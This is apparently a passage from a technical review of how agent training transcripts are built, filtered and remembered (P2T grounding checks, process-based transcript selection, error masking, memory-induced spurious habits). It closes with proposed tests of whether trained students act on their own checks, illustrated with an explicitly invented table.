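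The same point matters more for agents, because their later steps depend on what files and tools have returned. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gives the best evidence of this. It describes a method, P2T, for producing better training transcripts from real software bugs. A language model with access to the developer's fix steers the teacher towards the facts needed to find it, and may rewrite single steps of the teacher's work. A grounding check requires each rewritten step to mention only files and functions that the agent has already seen, and to draw only conclusions that follow from earlier results.

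Without the check, a rewritten step could open the right file for no visible reason, because the model that wrote it already knew where the bug was. A student trained on that step can copy it without having that knowledge. When the researchers removed the check, the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter student on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, and a 14-billion-parameter student lost 8.2 points. *From Patches to Trajectories* attributes the losses to students taking the same kind of unjustified steps on new tasks. The scores alone cannot confirm this explanation, but the two versions differed only in the check, so the quality of the steps did affect success.

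The comparison with ordinary training is harder to interpret. A student trained on transcripts that had passed the tests reached 39.6%, while one trained on the same number of P2T transcripts reached 42.4%. The remaining 8 points came with additional transcripts, many from tasks that the teacher could not solve unaided. The gain with equal numbers of transcripts was positive in all eight combinations of student, teacher and benchmark, but small, at 0.6 to 2.8 points.

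### Selecting transcripts by how the agent worked

P2T rewrites transcripts, but it is simpler to choose among existing ones. In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked successful runs from the CoderForge collection by seven measures of how the agent worked, including whether its attention narrowed to a few files, whether its actions matched its stated intentions, and whether it changed its approach after an error. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 1,024 transcripts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified.

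| Training transcripts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Lowest-ranked | 21.8% |
| Highest-ranked | 27.6% |
| Highest-ranked, matched in length to the random set | 27.0% |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

This study includes the equal-length control that the search experiment lacks. Matching the lengths reduced the 2.8-point advantage over random transcripts by only 0.6 points, so length was probably not the main reason for the advantage.

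The advantage, 14 tasks out of 500, is uncertain because Li and colleagues trained each student only once. If two students disagree on as many tasks as repeated runs of GPT-5 mini did, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, not counting variation from retraining. The 5.8-point gap between students trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked transcripts is more convincing. It suggests that copying disorganised transcripts can do harm, even though every transcript in both sets ended with a working fix.

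Li and colleagues then applied some of the same measures to the students' own runs.

| Measure | Highest-ranked training transcripts | Student trained on them | Student trained on random transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps | 34.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| Focus of attention | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Changing approach after an error | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The last measure is 0 when an agent responds to an error by repeating the same kind of action on the same files, and 1 when it changes both. The teacher usually changed at least one, but the student usually changed neither, and it adapted slightly less than a student trained on random transcripts. It had learned the teacher's shorter runs and narrower focus but not its response to errors.

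Some of the fall from 0.83 to 0.19 may be due to the tasks, since the training transcripts were all successes, while the student's runs included failures in which it could repeat an error many times. But the student trained on random transcripts scored higher on the same test tasks, so selecting transcripts that show good recovery does not guarantee that the student will recover well.

P2T students also picked up the simpler habits. Their training transcripts contained 31% less rereading of files than ordinary ones, and on new tasks they reread 19.5% less than ordinary students. A student can avoid rereading a file by noticing that its contents are already in the transcript. Recovering from an error is harder to learn from a few examples because the student has to understand the error.

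### Leaving out the mistakes

Developers disagree about whether training transcripts should contain errors. *VeriGraph* (2026), on agents for data analysis, describes removing transcripts in which more than half the pieces of code fail, but keeping those with small mistakes that the agent later repairs. This is meant to teach agents to recover from mistakes, since transcripts without mistakes contain no examples of recovery.

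A student might also learn to make the mistakes. To prevent this, developers can leave an error in the history but exclude from the loss the step that caused it, so that the student practises repairing the error without learning to make it. P2T tested a version of this method, which improved success by at most 1 point over ordinary training.

A more selective version trains only on good decisions. *RSI-Prime* (2026) applies it to agents that run experiments to train other models. A student trained this way made decisions that passed a quality assessment 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a student trained on whole transcripts and 91.7% for one trained on transcripts with only the tool-failure steps removed. Checks made up a large share of these decisions, but the advantage was almost as large without them. These figures measure the quality of single decisions, and an agent can make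 many good decisions and still fail at its task.

Training on more transcripts does not make up for choosing them poorly. *Dockerless* (2026) reports that 16,000 unfiltered transcripts of software repair did not improve a student model. A set of 4,000 that a verifier ranked highly raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified to 60.6%, compared with 58.2% for 4,000 chosen at random. The verifier judged the resulting programs, though, so the gain shows that selecting likely successes helps but provides little evidence about any particular behaviour.

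### Copying habits through memory

An agent can copy earlier behaviour without any training. Many agents store notes or transcripts from past tasks and retrieve those from similar tasks when a new one begins. If the records of successful tasks share a habit that did not contribute to success, the agent may repeat it.

*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) examines this risk with tasks designed to trigger it. In one example, an agent does chores in a simulated household. When a task involves heating food, the agent retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is usually the right action. The agent may come to treat the word "microwave" in a memory as a reason to go there, even when the current task doesn't call for it. The type of task is a confounder because it determines both what the agent retrieves and what it should do.

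With a memory system called A-Mem, one Qwen model's accuracy on ordinary household tasks rose from 51.9% to 76.3%. On tasks built around false links of this kind, the model relied on the link in 39.5% of cases, up from 10.6%. Some increase was inevitable, because an agent without memory has no misleading memories to follow. But the benefit and the harm have the same source, because a system that is good at finding similar cases will also find some whose similarity is misleading.

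Memory can also reinforce a habit over time, and it could reinforce a useless check as easily as a useful one. An agent that follows a misleading memory repeats the habit in a new transcript, which it may then store. If that run succeeds for some other reason, the agent has another successful example to copy.

### What to test before training a behaviour in

A developer should first find out whether the model lacks the behaviour or performs it badly. If the model already checks its work in nearly every run, as the agents in Luo and colleagues' study did, more examples of checking are unlikely to help. Training should then focus on what the model does after a check finds an error.

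The next step is to train several students that differ as little as possible. One should learn from transcripts with the behaviour, and another from successful transcripts of the same length, on the same tasks and from the same teacher, in which the behaviour is absent or rarer. A third should receive no SFT. If RL will follow, all of them should go through it before the comparison, because it can change the ranking. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the students trained on right answers scored highest before RL, but all three groups trained on behaviour-rich transcripts scored higher than them afterwards. Each version also needs several training runs. Averaging four would roughly halve the uncertainty due to chance differences between runs.

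These comparisons measure whether the training helps, but not whether the student acts on the results of its checks. To test this, a developer can give the student finished solutions, some correct and some with a planted error, and record how often it checks each kind and how often it changes them. The figures below are invented.

| | Solutions checked | Wrong solutions repaired | Right solutions broken |
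|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Student A | 95% | 22% | 6% |
| Student B | 95% | 60% | 5% |

Both students check far more often than before training, and counting the checks in their transcripts would not distinguish them. But only student B has learned to use checks to get more answers right. If 70% of first solutions are right, the final success rate is 72.5% before training, 72.4% for student A and 84.5% for student B.

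Some of the errors should come from the student's own earlier runs, since a student may detect the teacher's typical mistakes but not its own. The judge that labels the checks should be different from the one that selected the training transcripts. In Jin and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the transcripts, helped to define the behaviours and measured how often they occurred, so any of its own habits that it wrongly treated as good practice could have gone uncorrected at every stage.

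In a stricter test, the developer saves a run just after the student executes a check, then replays the rest many times with the real result and many times with an altered one, such as a failure in place of a pass. A student that has learned to use its checks will investigate the failure. If it submits its work equally often in both cases, the result of the check does not affect its decision to submit.
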